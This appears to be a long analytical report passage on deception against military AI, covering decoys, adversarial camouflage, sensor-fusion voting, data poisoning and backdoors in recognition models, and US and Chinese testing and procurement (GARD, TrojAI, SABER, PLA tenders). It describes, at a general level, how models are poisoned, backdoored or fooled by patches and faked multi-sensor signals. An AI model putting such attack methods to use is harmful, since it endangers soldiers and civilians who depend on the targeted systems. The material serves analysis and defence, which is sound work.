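Decoys can also be sounds. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a study for the think tank New America that draws on research visits to Ukraine, describes an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines, which played recordings of Ukrainian voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Dozens of armed ground robots, with small drones overhead, then attacked elsewhere and took a section of trench without any person crossing the line. The Russians had never faced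 an attack by robots alone, so the success is weak evidence of how much the voices contributed. The recordings were also meant to deceive people rather than AI, which makes the episode an example of traditional deception with newer equipment.

### Hiding against finding

Decoys and paint may only delay detection if AI makes armies much better at finding things. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) quotes Christian Brose of the arms company Anduril, who expects hiding to become "far more difficult, if not impossible" as the world fills with sensors. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre also expects AI to make hiding harder for forces, but concludes that this will make camouflage and decoys more important.

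Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued for years that AI may help the hider more than the seeker. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, proposed that armies could build "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception automatically. They pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes and another tries to spot them, so that both improve. The technique could imitate the radar or radio signature of a missile launcher. It could also produce scenes that make no sense to people or software, which would confuse an enemy without leading it to any particular false belief.

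In their view, the hider starts with better information. He can study his own forces as closely as he likes and test his tricks against them, while the finder has to work from partial data that may be false. The hider can also add a few false signals to his genuine traffic, so that the finder never collects a clean sample to compare with the fakes. But the hider has to test his fakes against a program that is only his guess at what the finder uses, so fakes that beat it may not beat the finder's real software.

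In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's 2023 book on AI and nuclear war, Lin (2025) gives two reasons why more sensors may not help. The first is that data can be wrong, and a commander needs some theory of which data to ignore, which he cannot get from the data he doubts. The second is the amount of calculation involved.

Software that combines data from a radar, a camera and a radio receiver has to work out which detections belong to the same object. If each sensor detects ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the detections. If the enemy adds ten decoys that all three sensors pick up, the number of possible matches has 37 digits. Good software does not try them all, but ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* reports that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly in every case.

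Lin admires the argument but points out that its result concerns the worst case. Most battles may produce easier cases, and software can often find a nearly correct answer much faster than the best answer. However, both replies rely on assumptions about the battlefield that a competent deceiver will try to make false. Planning hundreds of decoys and movements so that they look consistent is also hard, but the deceiver needs only a good enough plan, and he knows where his real forces are.

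ScienceBlog's article summarises *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report by seven researchers, including Geist. It describes a fog of war machine as software that directs swarms of decoys, times troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generates false radio traffic and sometimes reveals real forces to add to the confusion. Burdette and his colleagues recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", where mass means large numbers of cheap weapons.

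When both sides have large numbers of drones and decoys, the drones make the decoys less effective. Decoys protect the guns only while the enemy is short of ammunition, and an enemy with thousands of cheap drones can hit every target its software reports. A decoy would then be worth the cost of the drones the enemy uses on it, which would fall each year if drones became cheaper.

Geist makes a strong case that sensors will not soon reveal everything, but a weaker one that hiders will win, because a finder doesn't need to see everything. Ukrainian drones have destroyed trucks far behind the front while presumably missing many others. The 2026 report is a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment, not a test, and the evidence from exercises is limited. Ryan and Singer found that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on the lessons of Ukraine examined deception.

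The nuclear consequences are also uncertain. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, reads Geist as offering some reassurance, since missiles that an enemy cannot reliably find will survive to deter it. That should reassure Chinese researchers who worry that their launchers are vulnerable. Geist and Blumenthal were more pessimistic. They expected a "more jittery world", in which states that know they are being deceived cannot judge the military balance, so they stay on alert.

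### Finding out whether the trick worked

NATO's principles for deception, as Ryan and Singer list them, include the question of whether friendly forces can collect information that confirms the enemy is deceived. This is difficult but possible when the target is a person. Spies and intercepted messages may reveal what a general believes, and the movement of his reserves may confirm it. A model's failure to detect a truck leaves no such evidence, because nothing happens as a result.

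Suppose an army sends 50 painted trucks and 50 plain ones down the same roads, and loses five painted trucks and ten plain ones. This is weak evidence that the paint works, because if it did nothing and every truck had a 15% chance of being hit, a gap at least that large in the paint's favour would still occur about one time in ten. With 500 trucks of each kind and the same proportions lost, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the army would have to send out 500 plain trucks that it could have painted, and the enemy might retrain its software before the results were in.

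When the enemy stops using a system, the attacker cannot be sure that his attack was the cause, because the enemy's computers may have crashed on their own. The system's owner often cannot tell either. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Ukrainian commanders face the same doubt when their battlefield software malfunctions.

Poisoning is the hardest of these attacks to rely on, because the attacker cannot know whether the backdoor survived or whether the weapon overhead runs the poisoned model. A prudent commander would hesitate to send troops across open ground on the strength of an intelligence officer's belief that a patch on their helmets will blind the enemy's drones. The commander would probably want smoke as well, and would then be unable to tell whether the patch had worked.

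Decoys give the clearest feedback, because a destroyed dummy proves that the enemy spent a weapon on it. It does not prove that a model was fooled, since a person may have chosen the target. The enemy may also have learned to recognise the dummies but still hit one now and then with a cheap drone, so that the other side keeps building and relying on them.

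## What the expectation of attack demands of system design

An army often can't tell whether an enemy has fooled its software, so it has to prepare before it sees an attack. It can require more than a good test score from the systems it buys. Each extra requirement adds expense, takes time or reduces performance, and an informed enemy can usually find a way around it.

### Why an accuracy test says little

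Developers usually hold back some labelled pictures from training, run the finished model on them and report the share it gets right. That share is an average,

$$A = \sum_i p_i a_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pictures of kind $i$ and $a_i$ is the model's accuracy on that kind. Suppose a model recognises 98% of plain trucks and 10% of striped ones, and one truck in every thousand in the test has stripes. The average is 97.9%. The developers set the values of $p_i$ when they chose the test pictures, but in war the enemy sets them. If he stripes all his trucks, accuracy drops to 10% without any change to the model.

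Avengers, a Ukrainian defence ministry system, detects about 70% of enemy targets in drone video, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. An attacker would want to know what the missed 30% have in common. If most were vehicles under one kind of net, the Russians could put that net on everything, but they could not exploit random misses.

A more useful test gives a separate result for each condition and highlights the worst. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that the Avengers team keeps a set of pictures that it never uses in training. For a given tank, these include other colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. Starck and colleagues also recommend tools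 that attack a model with known methods before it enters service. Both approaches cover only the tricks that testers have thought of. Testing against a person who sees the results and tries again gives a better idea of what an enemy would do, but it takes longer and costs more.

### Three sensors and a vote

Combining several kinds of sensor is the obvious answer to paint, which does little against a thermal camera.

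Suppose that a camera, a thermal imager and a radar each mistake a decoy for a real gun 30% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If the software reports a gun whenever at least two sensors agree, the chance that it accepts a decoy is

$$3 \times (0.3^2 \times 0.7) + 0.3^3 = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6\%.$$

If all three must agree, the chance is only $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. Suppose instead that the enemy builds decoys with the right shape, heat and radar echo, as the 2025 essay in *PLA Daily* recommends, and that any decoy good enough to fool one sensor also fools the others. If 30% of the decoys are that good, both rules accept 30% of them, and the extra sensors add no protection.

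Requiring sensors to agree also causes missed targets. In the table, each sensor is assumed to find 90% of real guns, except in the last column, where the enemy has covered his guns so that one sensor finds only 30% of them. That sensor is the only one in the first row.

| Rule | Decoys accepted, independent mistakes | Decoys accepted, every signature copied | Real guns found | Real guns found, hidden from one sensor |
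|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 30% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 30% | 97.2% | 86.4% |
| All three | 2.7% | 30% | 72.9% | 24.3% |

The strictest rule, which requires every sensor to agree, works very well against cheap decoys but very poorly against hiding, because an enemy can hide a gun by beating just one sensor. An army short of ammunition might still choose it, while one that fears a surprise attack would do better with a two-of-three vote. Voting also needs sensors that are usually right. If each sensor independently accepted 70% of decoys, a two-of-three vote would accept 78.4%.

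Ukrainian air defence comes close to requiring agreement between two kinds of sensor, microphones and radar. Zvook, a network of microphones with software that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, covers about 20,000 square kilometres. CSIS reports that crews keep many radars off until Zvook raises an alert, because transmitting may attract a Russian attack. This protects the radars, but a drone too quiet for the microphones to detect may also fly past a radar that is still off.

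Research on self-driving cars suggests that real systems with more than one sensor can still depend mostly on one. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs with eight kinds of interference on the camera images and three on the radar data. Interference with the camera images did far more damage, largely because the designs relied mainly on the camera.

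Attackers can also make false signals match across sensors. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added a false object at the same position in camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data from 400 road scenes, and deceived the software in 85.5% of attempts. They altered recorded data and did not build the projectors and transmitters that a real attack would need. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes physical attacks: 3D-printed objects that escaped detection by camera and lidar together in 2021, and a 2024 study that attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object. All these attacks took place at the short distances of road traffic, and matching several signatures for a drone that may approach from any side is presumably harder.

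Each added sensor requires more training as well as more hardware. A source told Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that tracking with a thermal camera at night and with an ordinary one by day are different problems, each with its own training and evaluation. On a small drone whose guidance module costs $50 to $100, a second sensor may cost more than the module. A second sensor is probably still worth buying for larger systems, because the enemy can afford fewer decoys with a heater and a radar reflector than painted boards.

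One camera can sometimes provide two checks on a target, because it records movement as well as appearance. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluates comparing the two to detect disguised uncrewed boats. A drone boat disguised as a fishing vessel might give itself away by turning like a speedboat. Its controller can sail it slowly to maintain the disguise, but that gives the defenders more time to observe it.

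### Records of where data came from

Provenance, the record of where data came from and who has altered it, is a defence against poisoning. For each picture, developers store its source, its date and the name of whoever labelled it. They also store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file; the code changes if anyone alters a single pixel. If they later discover that a supplier was hostile, they can remove that supplier's pictures and retrain, instead of having to distrust the whole collection.

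Since nobody can check every picture by hand, Starck and colleagues prefer general rules for handling data, backed by technical controls and trained staff. Ukraine's experience supports this approach. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that the country has opened more than two million hours of combat footage to allies and adds over five terabytes a day. One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to view the existing footage.

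Companies that want to train models on Avengers Labs, the platform of Ukraine's defence ministry, must show that they have no ties to Russia. The rule is mainly meant to prevent leaks, but it also blocks one way to sabotage the models. Other Ukrainian developers use open-source pictures, including some from social media, where the Russian army can also post. A record of a picture's origin would show which account posted it but seldom who was behind the account.

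Even a perfect record doesn't help against the red-star trick, in which an army marks its own vehicles before its enemy photographs them. The photographs are genuine, so developers have to look for suspicious patterns in the pictures themselves. *AutoDetect* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures, to detect poisoned training data for military recognition software. Autoencoders tend to rebuild unfamiliar details badly, so a patch on a few pictures may stand out, but a star on every tank probably would not, because an autoencoder trained on the same pictures would learn to rebuild the star too.

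### Models that decline to answer

A simple classifier trained on tanks, trucks and cars will label a picture of a cow as one of the three. Its reported confidence is an unreliable sign of error. Starck and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. Developers can add a separate measure of how far a new picture is from anything in the training data, and have the software answer "unknown" when the distance is too great.

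False alarms are the main drawback of software that flags disguised vehicles. Suppose an army's drones see 10,000 vehicles a day, of which 20 are disguised. The software flags 80% of the disguised vehicles and 5% of the rest, which makes 16 correct alarms and 499 false ones. An analyst who spends a minute on each alarm will work for more than eight and a half hours, and about one alarm in 32 will be correct.

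If an armed drone ignores whatever it labels "unknown", soldiers can avoid attack by painting stripes on their truck. The label is useful only if the drone then sends the image to a person, who can easily recognise a painted truck, as Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL. That requires a working link and someone with time to look.

An enemy who knows that the software flags unfamiliar objects might paint odd patterns on barns and wrecks until the analysts stop checking the flags or make the flagging less sensitive. He can also disguise a missile launcher as an ordinary goods lorry, which the software already recognises. If he has captured the software, he can calculate an alteration that defeats both the classifier and the flagging.

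### Retraining at the front

Retraining counters a disguise that has already appeared. Someone has to notice that the model is missing vehicles, then collect and label pictures of them, before developers can retrain the model, test the new version and send it out.

The Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone or missile, and then updates all the stations remotely. Retraining a model to recognise painted vehicles may take longer, since Humphreys expects it to need thousands of pictures, after which the Russians can change the pattern. Ukrainian companies save time by training small models on small datasets, which also suits the cheap chips on their drones.

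If retraining takes $R$ days and the enemy changes his disguise every $T$ days, the model works badly for about $R/T$ of the time. If retraining takes a week and the pattern changes every four weeks, that is a quarter of the time. If the enemy repaints every ten days, it rises to 70%, and the owner would have to retrain in two days to bring it down to 20%. But the enemy must repaint thousands of trucks each time, and a model that has learned an old pattern should still recognise it if it returns.

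A Pentagon project called AMMO cut the time needed to update the models for the US Navy's underwater drones from six months to a few days, according to Verdict. *Arize Ai — AMMO*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, lists monitoring after deployment and rapid retraining among the project's requirements, partly to account for "adversarial activity". In Ukraine, drones can become obsolete in less than six months. The Estonian company KrattWorks expected its first drones there to last about six months before a redesign, but jamming made them obsolete within three, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Because the cause was jamming, the case is evidence of the pace of the war but not of how fast disguises change.

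Schuyler Moore of US Central Command wanted users to label new data themselves and send it off for retraining, The Defense Post reported. Users see new disguises first, but they will also make mistakes under pressure, and the enemy chooses what the newest pictures show. A hurried update might make a model better at detecting striped trucks but worse at detecting plain ones. Developers can catch this by testing every new version on a fixed set of older pictures, and they should keep the previous version ready to restore. These checks make updates slower but safer.

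### Varied models and secret ones

An army that fields ten different models limits the damage from a trick that defeats one of them, and a captured drone exposes only one model. Ukraine has some of this variety as a side effect of developers often retraining models for one sector of the front and one type of drone, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

These models may be less varied than they look, because most started from free open-source ones and may have inherited the same weaknesses. Even models with different origins can fail against the same attack. *VFACamou* (2026) describes patterned clothing meant to hide people from drones, and reports that it greatly reduced detection by several widely used models. Each additional model also needs its own tests and updates, and soldiers have less chance to learn how any one model tends to fail.

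Secrecy is meant to keep the enemy from studying the model at all. CSIS reports that Russia can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. One Ukrainian guidance system, VGI-9, needs a PIN before each mission, so an enemy can't easily use a captured drone against its owners. But encryption doesn't stop an enemy from sending out vehicles to see which ones provoke a response. Starck and colleagues suggest restricting who can see the outputs and keeping strict account of devices an enemy might capture, but neither measure hides what a drone attacks.

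In RAND's 2022 test, the attack made the model nearly useless, and secrecy improved its performance by only ten percentage points. Secrecy may help more on a battlefield, where an attacker can't run thousands of trials.

### Computing on board, and working without AI

A drone with its own computer can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The Ukrainian-made Lupynis guides itself over the last 500 metres after a person has selected the target, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). CSIS's interviews suggest that such guidance raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. The people interviewed make or use these drones, so they may have overstated the improvement, but it is large enough that some exaggeration would not erase it.

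Once a drone loses its link, nobody can correct its mistakes. If it has locked on to a decoy, it will hit the decoy, and an enemy who knows that it flies the last 500 metres without a link can put smoke and decoys there. The danger grows on longer flights. An expert told UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that an error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. The company DevDroid makes machine guns that find and track people automatically, but it has left out automatic fire because the software may not distinguish Ukrainian soldiers from Russians in similar uniforms, according to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Putting the model on the drone also makes it harder to keep secret, because the enemy gets a copy whenever a drone lands intact.

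A fallback is a way to do the job without AI, such as flying by hand or plotting reports on a paper map. It limits the damage from any attack on the software, including attacks nobody foresaw, but only if people keep practising. CSIS reports that most missions with small hand-flown attack drones succeed 10–15% of the time, compared with 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. A soldier can learn to operate the automated versions in 30 minutes to a day. An army that trains all its pilots only on these will have few who can fly well when the software fails. A real fallback therefore takes months of training in a skill that seems unnecessary while the software works. The PLA proposals to train commanders to overrule their systems address the same problem in headquarters.

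The enemy may want to trigger the fallback, because it performs worse than the software does when working properly. Units therefore need a rule, agreed beforehand, for when to switch off the software and when to trust it again. One simple check is to show it a known vehicle each morning and see whether it still identifies the vehicle correctly. That would reveal a fault or a bad update but not a weakness to one disguise.

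### Showing why the software chose a target

In the system that CSIS saw demonstrated, a red square appears around a target when the pilot confirms it, but the display does not show why the software selected that target. A display that helped officers detect deception would show an enlarged image of the target, which sensors agreed, how old the reports were and whether they came from separate sources. For example, an officer who sees "tank, 94%" beside a thermal image of a cold vehicle has reason to hesitate.

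If an operator spends 30 seconds looking at each of 270 reported targets, the checks take two and a quarter hours, by which time the guns may have moved. Pictures also need more bandwidth than labels, and jamming may cut the link. An army could keep the full display for expensive missiles and targets near civilians, and accept a quick glance elsewhere. The enemy could respond by building decoys that also fool people, or by using so many decoys that nobody has time to check every reported target.

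Software that explains its recommendations in sentences deserves more suspicion than software that displays the evidence, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with the calculation behind the recommendation.

### Which measures help without an enemy

Snow, a dirty lens or a new type of truck can make a model fail in much the same way as paint does. Several of these measures are therefore worth having even if no enemy ever attacks the software.

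| Measure | Reliability and control in ordinary use | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Several sensors | Better in fog, rain and darkness | Little effect |
| Provenance | Developers can trace mistakes to their source | Easier |
| "Unknown" answers | People see the doubtful cases | Easier |
| Fast retraining | Better, if developers test each version | Harder, because versions change quickly |
| Varied models | One fault no longer stops everything | Harder, because there is more to test |
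| Secret models | No improvement | Harder |
| Computing on board | Survives lost links, but people lose control | Harder, if the records explode with the drone |
| Fallback without AI | People can continue after any failure | Little effect |
| Displays with reasons | People can catch errors | Easier, if the system saves what it showed |

An army that doubts the danger from counter-AI can still justify provenance, "unknown" answers, fallbacks and better displays, because they also help when nobody is attacking. However, tests in bad weather don't replace tests with an opponent, and some protections make ordinary performance worse. For example, the rule that all three sensors must agree misses 27% of the real guns.

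Secrecy is the hardest requirement to reconcile with the others. It keeps an enemy from studying the model, but it also keeps out allies, independent researchers and investigators of a mistaken strike, any of whom might have found a flaw before the enemy did. At Avengers Labs, approved companies train their models on its data inside a protected environment without taking the data away. Inspectors could test a secret model in a similar environment without receiving a copy. This would be only a partial solution, because a thorough inspection produces a list of the inputs on which the model fails, which is the document an enemy would most like to steal. An army could publish who inspected a model and how, but it would probably have to keep that list secret.

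## How procurement and testing have responded

An armed force's spending on contracts and testers usually reveals more about its priorities than what its officers publish. The United States publishes budgets, laws and programme descriptions, China publishes some of its tenders, and Russia publishes little beyond plans and the names of organisations. Any comparison of the three therefore partly reflects how open they are.

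### Why armies field early

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, who warned about poisoned data in *PLA Daily* in 2020, also explained in that article why armies would run the risk. They wrote that developers could not yet ensure that AI systems were robust and predictable, but they expected states to press ahead because AI promises a strategic advantage and no great power dares to fall behind. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

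The invented scores below show how the dilemma works. Each number is one state's benefit, given its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| State tests fully | 3 | 0 |
| State fields early | 5 | 1 |

A state scores higher by fielding early whether its rival tests (5 instead of 3) or also fields early (1 instead of 0). Both states therefore field early and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

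Suppose states expect enemy attacks to take three points from an untested system and none from a tested one. Fielding early then scores 2 or −2 instead of 5 or 1, and testing is always the better choice. If the expected loss is less than one point, fielding early is still better whatever the rival does. If it is between one and two points, a state does best by choosing the opposite of its rival.

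An army that takes counter-AI seriously thus has a selfish reason to test its own models. But officials probably underestimate the damage that an attack on an untested model could do. They can see a rival's new drones on parade every year, while such an attack may come only in a war, after the people who approved the model have left office. Testing also reduces the damage without eliminating it, which makes the advantage of testing over not testing smaller.

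### American research on attack and defence

DARPA announced its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. DARPA (2019) gave a civilian example in which a few visual changes to a stop sign made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA wanted a theory of why models fail, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests built around realistic scenarios.

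The programme's most visible products are free tools, listed on the web page DARPA's *GARD*. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google worked on them. Armory is a virtual test bench where researchers can repeatedly test a defence against known attacks in different scenarios. It relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers evasion, poisoning, model theft and inference attacks. According to DARPA (2021), the library began outside the programme as a way for academics to share their work, and GARD set out to make it a standard. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors in real surroundings.

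In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that the agency had given some of the tools from its GARD programme to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US armed forces. As an example of the threat, he said that a sticker might make software mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Turek called the defences state of the art, which may be true, but contractors are not obliged to use them just because they are free.

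IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began the Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models. Research teams received collections of trained models, some with planted backdoors, and wrote software to identify the ones with backdoors. An army has much the same problem when it buys a model without seeing its training data.

In its later years the TrojAI programme put more effort into removing or weakening backdoors, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Other researchers now use its collections of test models. But the report still describes both finding and removing backdoors as difficult, and recommends defences at every stage of the supply chain. No available test could therefore support a certificate that a model contains no backdoor, so an army cannot sensibly demand one.

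In March 2025 DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program much closer to procurement. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that there was no well-developed way to check AI systems already on the battlefield for vulnerabilities. SABER is to build a red team equipped with what DARPA calls "counter-AI techniques". The team will attack American ground robots and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

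DARPA's *SABER* programme page states that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because researchers have mostly tested attacks in controlled conditions. This is striking, given that GARD had handed over its tools a year earlier. The risks could still be small, as RAND's trial with the Jeep suggested for printed patches.

SABER should last 24 months. Bastian set out the stages in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of planning, the red team spends nine months attacking ground vehicles in four exercises, then another nine doing the same with drones. That leaves about two months to write up the methods. Bastian thinks earlier work focused too much on the model, and wants the team to attack the sensors, data links and surroundings as well.

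DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives some idea of the tests. One bidder asked whether it was enough to defeat a single sensor, and mentioned a ground vehicle called RACER with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA replied that the team would have to consider effects on several sensors. It also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information about the target. This is a good design because it would show how much an enemy gains from capturing a drone, which RAND measured only on tiny images.

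The schedule is less reassuring, because some units could be driving RACER vehicles before the SABER red team has finished its work. On 14 January 2026 DARPA confirmed that RACER's driving software had passed its final tests and was ready for military units and commercial users, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). DARPA adds that several companies had already spun out of the project. A month later Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a SABER contract worth $3.9 million, and in May Kitware (2026) announced another, worth $4 million over two years. Companies sometimes start work before they announce it, but a two-year contract announced in May 2026 would run until about spring 2028.

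### Fewer testers and a legal duty

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded in 2021 that, with rare exceptions, engineers had treated the protection of AI systems as "an afterthought". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a general at an Air Force conference praised Major Rena DeHenre for proposing a central AI red team for the Pentagon. DARPA's SABER is the closest thing to her proposal, but it is a temporary research project whose work DARPA hopes others will continue.

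The natural office to take over SABER's work would be the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who buy them, and Bastian named it among SABER's partners. In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He gave redundant work as the reason, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but a service that wants a new system has less reason than an outside office to look for its failures, and the outside office now has fewer people to question the results.

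In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He listed testing and certification among the processes that delay fielding, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. A SABER exercise takes nine months. The comparison is rough because vehicles and language models need different tests, but 30 days leaves little time to check either for enemy tampering.

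Congress, by contrast, has pushed for more testing and security. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2024, it told the Pentagon's AI office to develop a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in large AI models, and ordered a study of weaknesses in military uses of AI. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, goes further. Section 1512 requires a policy for securing the Pentagon's AI systems against threats such as prompt injection and model theft. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as poisoned data and tampering, and to build the framework into contractors' obligations.

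The strategy makes these duties more important. Hegseth's board can waive the Pentagon's own rules but not a statute, so officials cannot drop the framework for being an obstacle. They do decide what goes into it, however, and could make it undemanding. A security framework also deals mostly with who can reach the data, code and weights. A supplier could comply fully and still deliver a model that misses striped trucks, because a model can have that flaw without anyone tampering with it.

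American policy aims for both speed and assurance. Since 2025, it has put speed first in decisions about when to field a system. Small research programmes still work on assurance, and laws still provide for it, but the effect of those laws depends on officials who have orders to move quickly.

### Spotting fakes or checking models

In *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, a July 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Mark Ginsberg, an analyst who writes about propaganda, argues that the Pentagon has spent its money on detecting fake pictures, video and audio while adversaries corrupt the models that analysts use to tell real from fake. A deepfake detector cannot help an officer who asks an AI assistant about the South China Sea and gets an answer shaped by enemy propaganda.

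His best evidence is an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. They found material from Russia's Pravda network and from Glassbridge, an influence operation close to the Chinese government. A major open model reproduced such content almost word for word when prompted. The audit is better evidence of poisoning than chatbot answers that cite Pravda pages. It shows that propaganda reaches training data, but not that the propaganda changes a model's answers to an analyst's ordinary questions.

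Ginsberg overstates the gap in spending when he writes that the problem appears in research but not in budgets. GARD covered poisoning, TrojAI spent years on backdoors, and SABER is paying companies now. He also claims that only full retraining can remove poisoned content, but in one experiment by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor gradually weakened as training continued on clean text.

His argument is stronger on the kind of system being tested. SABER attacks vehicles and drones that navigate with conventional machine learning. Bastian says that industry's red teams concentrate on language models, but Ginsberg objects that these exercises check whether a model produces harmful content when prompted, not whether someone has already influenced it. An analyst's AI assistant could therefore go untested for such influence.

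The gap is partly technical. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government pay expert teams to try to compromise models at leading AI companies, starting with one or two that volunteer. The paper acknowledges uncertainty about how to imitate an enemy who poisons data before training begins. Ginsberg's other remedy, a provenance standard for any model used in defence, looks more practical, though few commercial developers could trace every page used to train their models.

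### What the PLA asks companies for

Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology make it possible to compare what the PLA asks companies for with what worries Chinese experts. For the newer study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests in a larger set of documents, and had the model translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

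Most of the PLA requests are for small sums, and none is for a major weapons system. Many require delivery within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, trying many ideas quickly without expecting each to work. They cannot tell which products worked or entered service.

Several requests show that the PLA expects deception. It sought software to recognise camouflaged people and ways for missiles to tell targets from background clutter. Some of its requests for face recognition at military bases specified protection against spoofing or a check that the face belongs to a living person. The PLA has also set exact requirements, asking for cameras that identify people from a picture taken at 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy, and for an error rate below one in 10 million in capturing images. But average accuracy is a poor guide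 to how a system will perform when an opponent chooses the conditions.

The PLA asked for a system to detect deepfakes, with four detection models and three sets of test data, but Probasco and colleagues describe no request to protect a model from poisoned data or to search one for backdoors. The PLA did ask for tools to detect "cyber backdoors", but that request appears among those for maintaining networks, so it probably concerns ordinary software. Ginsberg's complaint could therefore apply to Beijing in much the same way.

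This absence is suggestive but proves little. The study leaves out secret documents, does not count requests by type, and sets aside most requests on robots, autonomous vehicles and chips for later work. A company could also build in protection without a separate tender. The requests do show a growing number of openings for an enemy. The PLA wants decision-support systems that gather news and social media through "deep web crawling" to predict unrest and political tension, and these will take in whatever an enemy publishes.

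Chinese specialists know about the weakness. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and analyses the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, staff at defence companies and institutes 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the rest gave no affiliation.

Many of the doubts Chinese authors raise concern data. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some units still record data on paper and seldom digitise it. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so models may be trained on conditions unlike those they would face in war. Some authors add that battle data would be hard to label reliably because the enemy may have staged what the sensors recorded. Others warn that an adversary could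 contaminate training data until the system becomes unusable, and that larger datasets are harder to protect.

The experts wrote that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation, that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that China lacks common standards for them. They proposed standard datasets for evaluating AI-enabled missiles, dedicated test sites, and tests of each drone both alone and as part of its swarm. They also doubted that AI was explainable, reliable or controllable enough to trust in war. Bresnick notes that Pentagon officials would recognize these concerns.

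The articles may not be well informed or candid. Many of their authors do not work for the PLA, those who know its secrets could not publish them, and censorship discourages open criticism. Bresnick therefore treats a recommendation as a sign of a shortcoming. This is reasonable, but it may sometimes mistake an ordinary research proposal for an admission of weakness. The articles also predate the tenders, so the PLA could have improved its standards since they were written.

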